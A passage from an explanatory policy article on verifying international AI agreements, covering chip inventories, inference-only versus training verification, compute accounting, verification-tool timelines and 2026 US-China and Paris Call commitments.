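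| Pachocki | No model below an agreed perplexity until safety research reaches a milestone | Shared test, probably with auditors | Training algorithms and data, if auditors look for cheating | No shared test yet | Delay to better pre-trained models |

The packages differ more in their final rules than in their first step. The draft treaty, Plan A and whole-lab inspection all begin by finding the chips, and Dean and Larsen's auditors have to rule out undisclosed compute. Governments could therefore start an inventory of chips now, even if they disagree about the eventual rule. The best step after that depends on which checks are ready when the inventory is complete and how much each side will let the other see.

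### Are totals enough?

Cankaya, who designed the system of network taps and sealed replay facilities, doubts that compute totals are enough to expose secret AI development. For example, two data centres might report the same amount of inference while one serves customers and the other generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's figures strengthen this argument, since they suggest that a compute total that once marked the frontier now covers much ordinary development. But knowing the total can be enough when it is very small. A country with a few hundred AI chips can't train a frontier model in any reasonable time, so the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips are used for. The United States and China have millions of H100-equivalents, and for them Cankaya is probably right about any agreement that leaves most of the chips running.

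### The dispute over inference-only verification

An inference-only rule is the coarsest rule that still keeps data centres useful, and it has attracted much of the recent engineering work. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against devoting all or most technical and political effort to it. The alternative is training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers this arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui doesn't call inference-only work useless or argue for turning straight to training verification.

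Plan A forbids training in its first stage and allows it under supervision in its second. If engineers had built tools to verify only the first stage, the parties would have to choose between prolonging the total halt and letting training resume unchecked. Astral Codex Ten expects a long halt to break the agreement. A long halt would also stop developers from training models to be safer.

There are technical limits as well. Suppose that a state hides a share *h* of its chips, and that bandwidth limits and memory wipes slow forbidden training on the rest by a factor *s*. Compared with a state under no restrictions, its capacity for forbidden training is about

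h + (1 − h) ÷ s

If 1.5 per cent of the chips are hidden, slowing the monitored chips tenfold leaves the state with 11 per cent of its normal capacity. Slowing them 100-fold leaves 2.5 per cent, and 1,000-fold leaves 1.6 per cent. Beyond a factor of about 100, finding more hidden chips helps more than tightening the limits on the monitored ones. These figures assume that neither group of chips can make the other more useful, though reinforcement learning might allow this.

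Inference-only verification is still a reasonable place to begin, because it exposes few secrets and its main parts have worked in small tests. But work on verified training has to start at the same time, since it will take longer.

### Does every rule need compute accounting?

Lifland also argues for compute accounting under rules that don't mention compute. For example, a rule might require a company to wait some months before using a new model for its own research. An auditor would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' requests and check that no internal job runs the model. The auditor would also have to check that the company isn't getting research done through models it sells to the public or through a competitor's models.

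Rules that require safeguards have the same problem. A company that hasn't installed the required monitoring would have to stop training until it did, and somebody would have to confirm that it had stopped. The company could also turn off the monitoring on undisclosed chips.

The argument is strongest for the inventory, because a company can break any ban by using chips that nobody has found. Not every rule needs a detailed account of how the known chips are used. A cap on chips owned doesn't need one, and a data centre with limited bandwidth and regular memory wipes needs a less detailed one, because its equipment makes large training runs impractical. Lifland reports only medium confidence in the argument and acknowledges that it may miss some considerations.

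### Who is building the tools, and how long will it take?

Two of the builders describe their projects in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, the engineering firm that tested memory wipes, is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and building a pilot system to rerun samples of the chips' work. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Outside testing is valuable because builders have run many of the earlier tests on their own designs. The post gives no date by which either system could go into service.

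Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A at one to two years away, though its author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to organisations that build such tools. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that measures to block training might take around a year to implement. Governments that began a year before an agreement would have had two years of development by the end of its first year. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate covers a harder task, which includes secret military work.

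The shorter estimates are for inference-only checks, and they assume that governments pay for the work and that prototypes for one rack scale up to whole data centres. Nobody has yet shown that the prototypes scale up this way. A treaty signed in early 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on chip counts, human inspectors and switched-off data centres.

### What governments have agreed

Political interest in verification grew quickly in 2026. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

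Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After another meeting in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies a quantity or activity that an inspector could check.

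The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described something closer to a rule, under which humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Such a rule would also be among the hardest to verify, because it concerns how armies use AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI laboratories agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety. In the Paris Call of 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

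No published commitment from these talks contains a verifiable limit on chips, training runs or methods. IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together, which they could do before anyone agreed on a limit.
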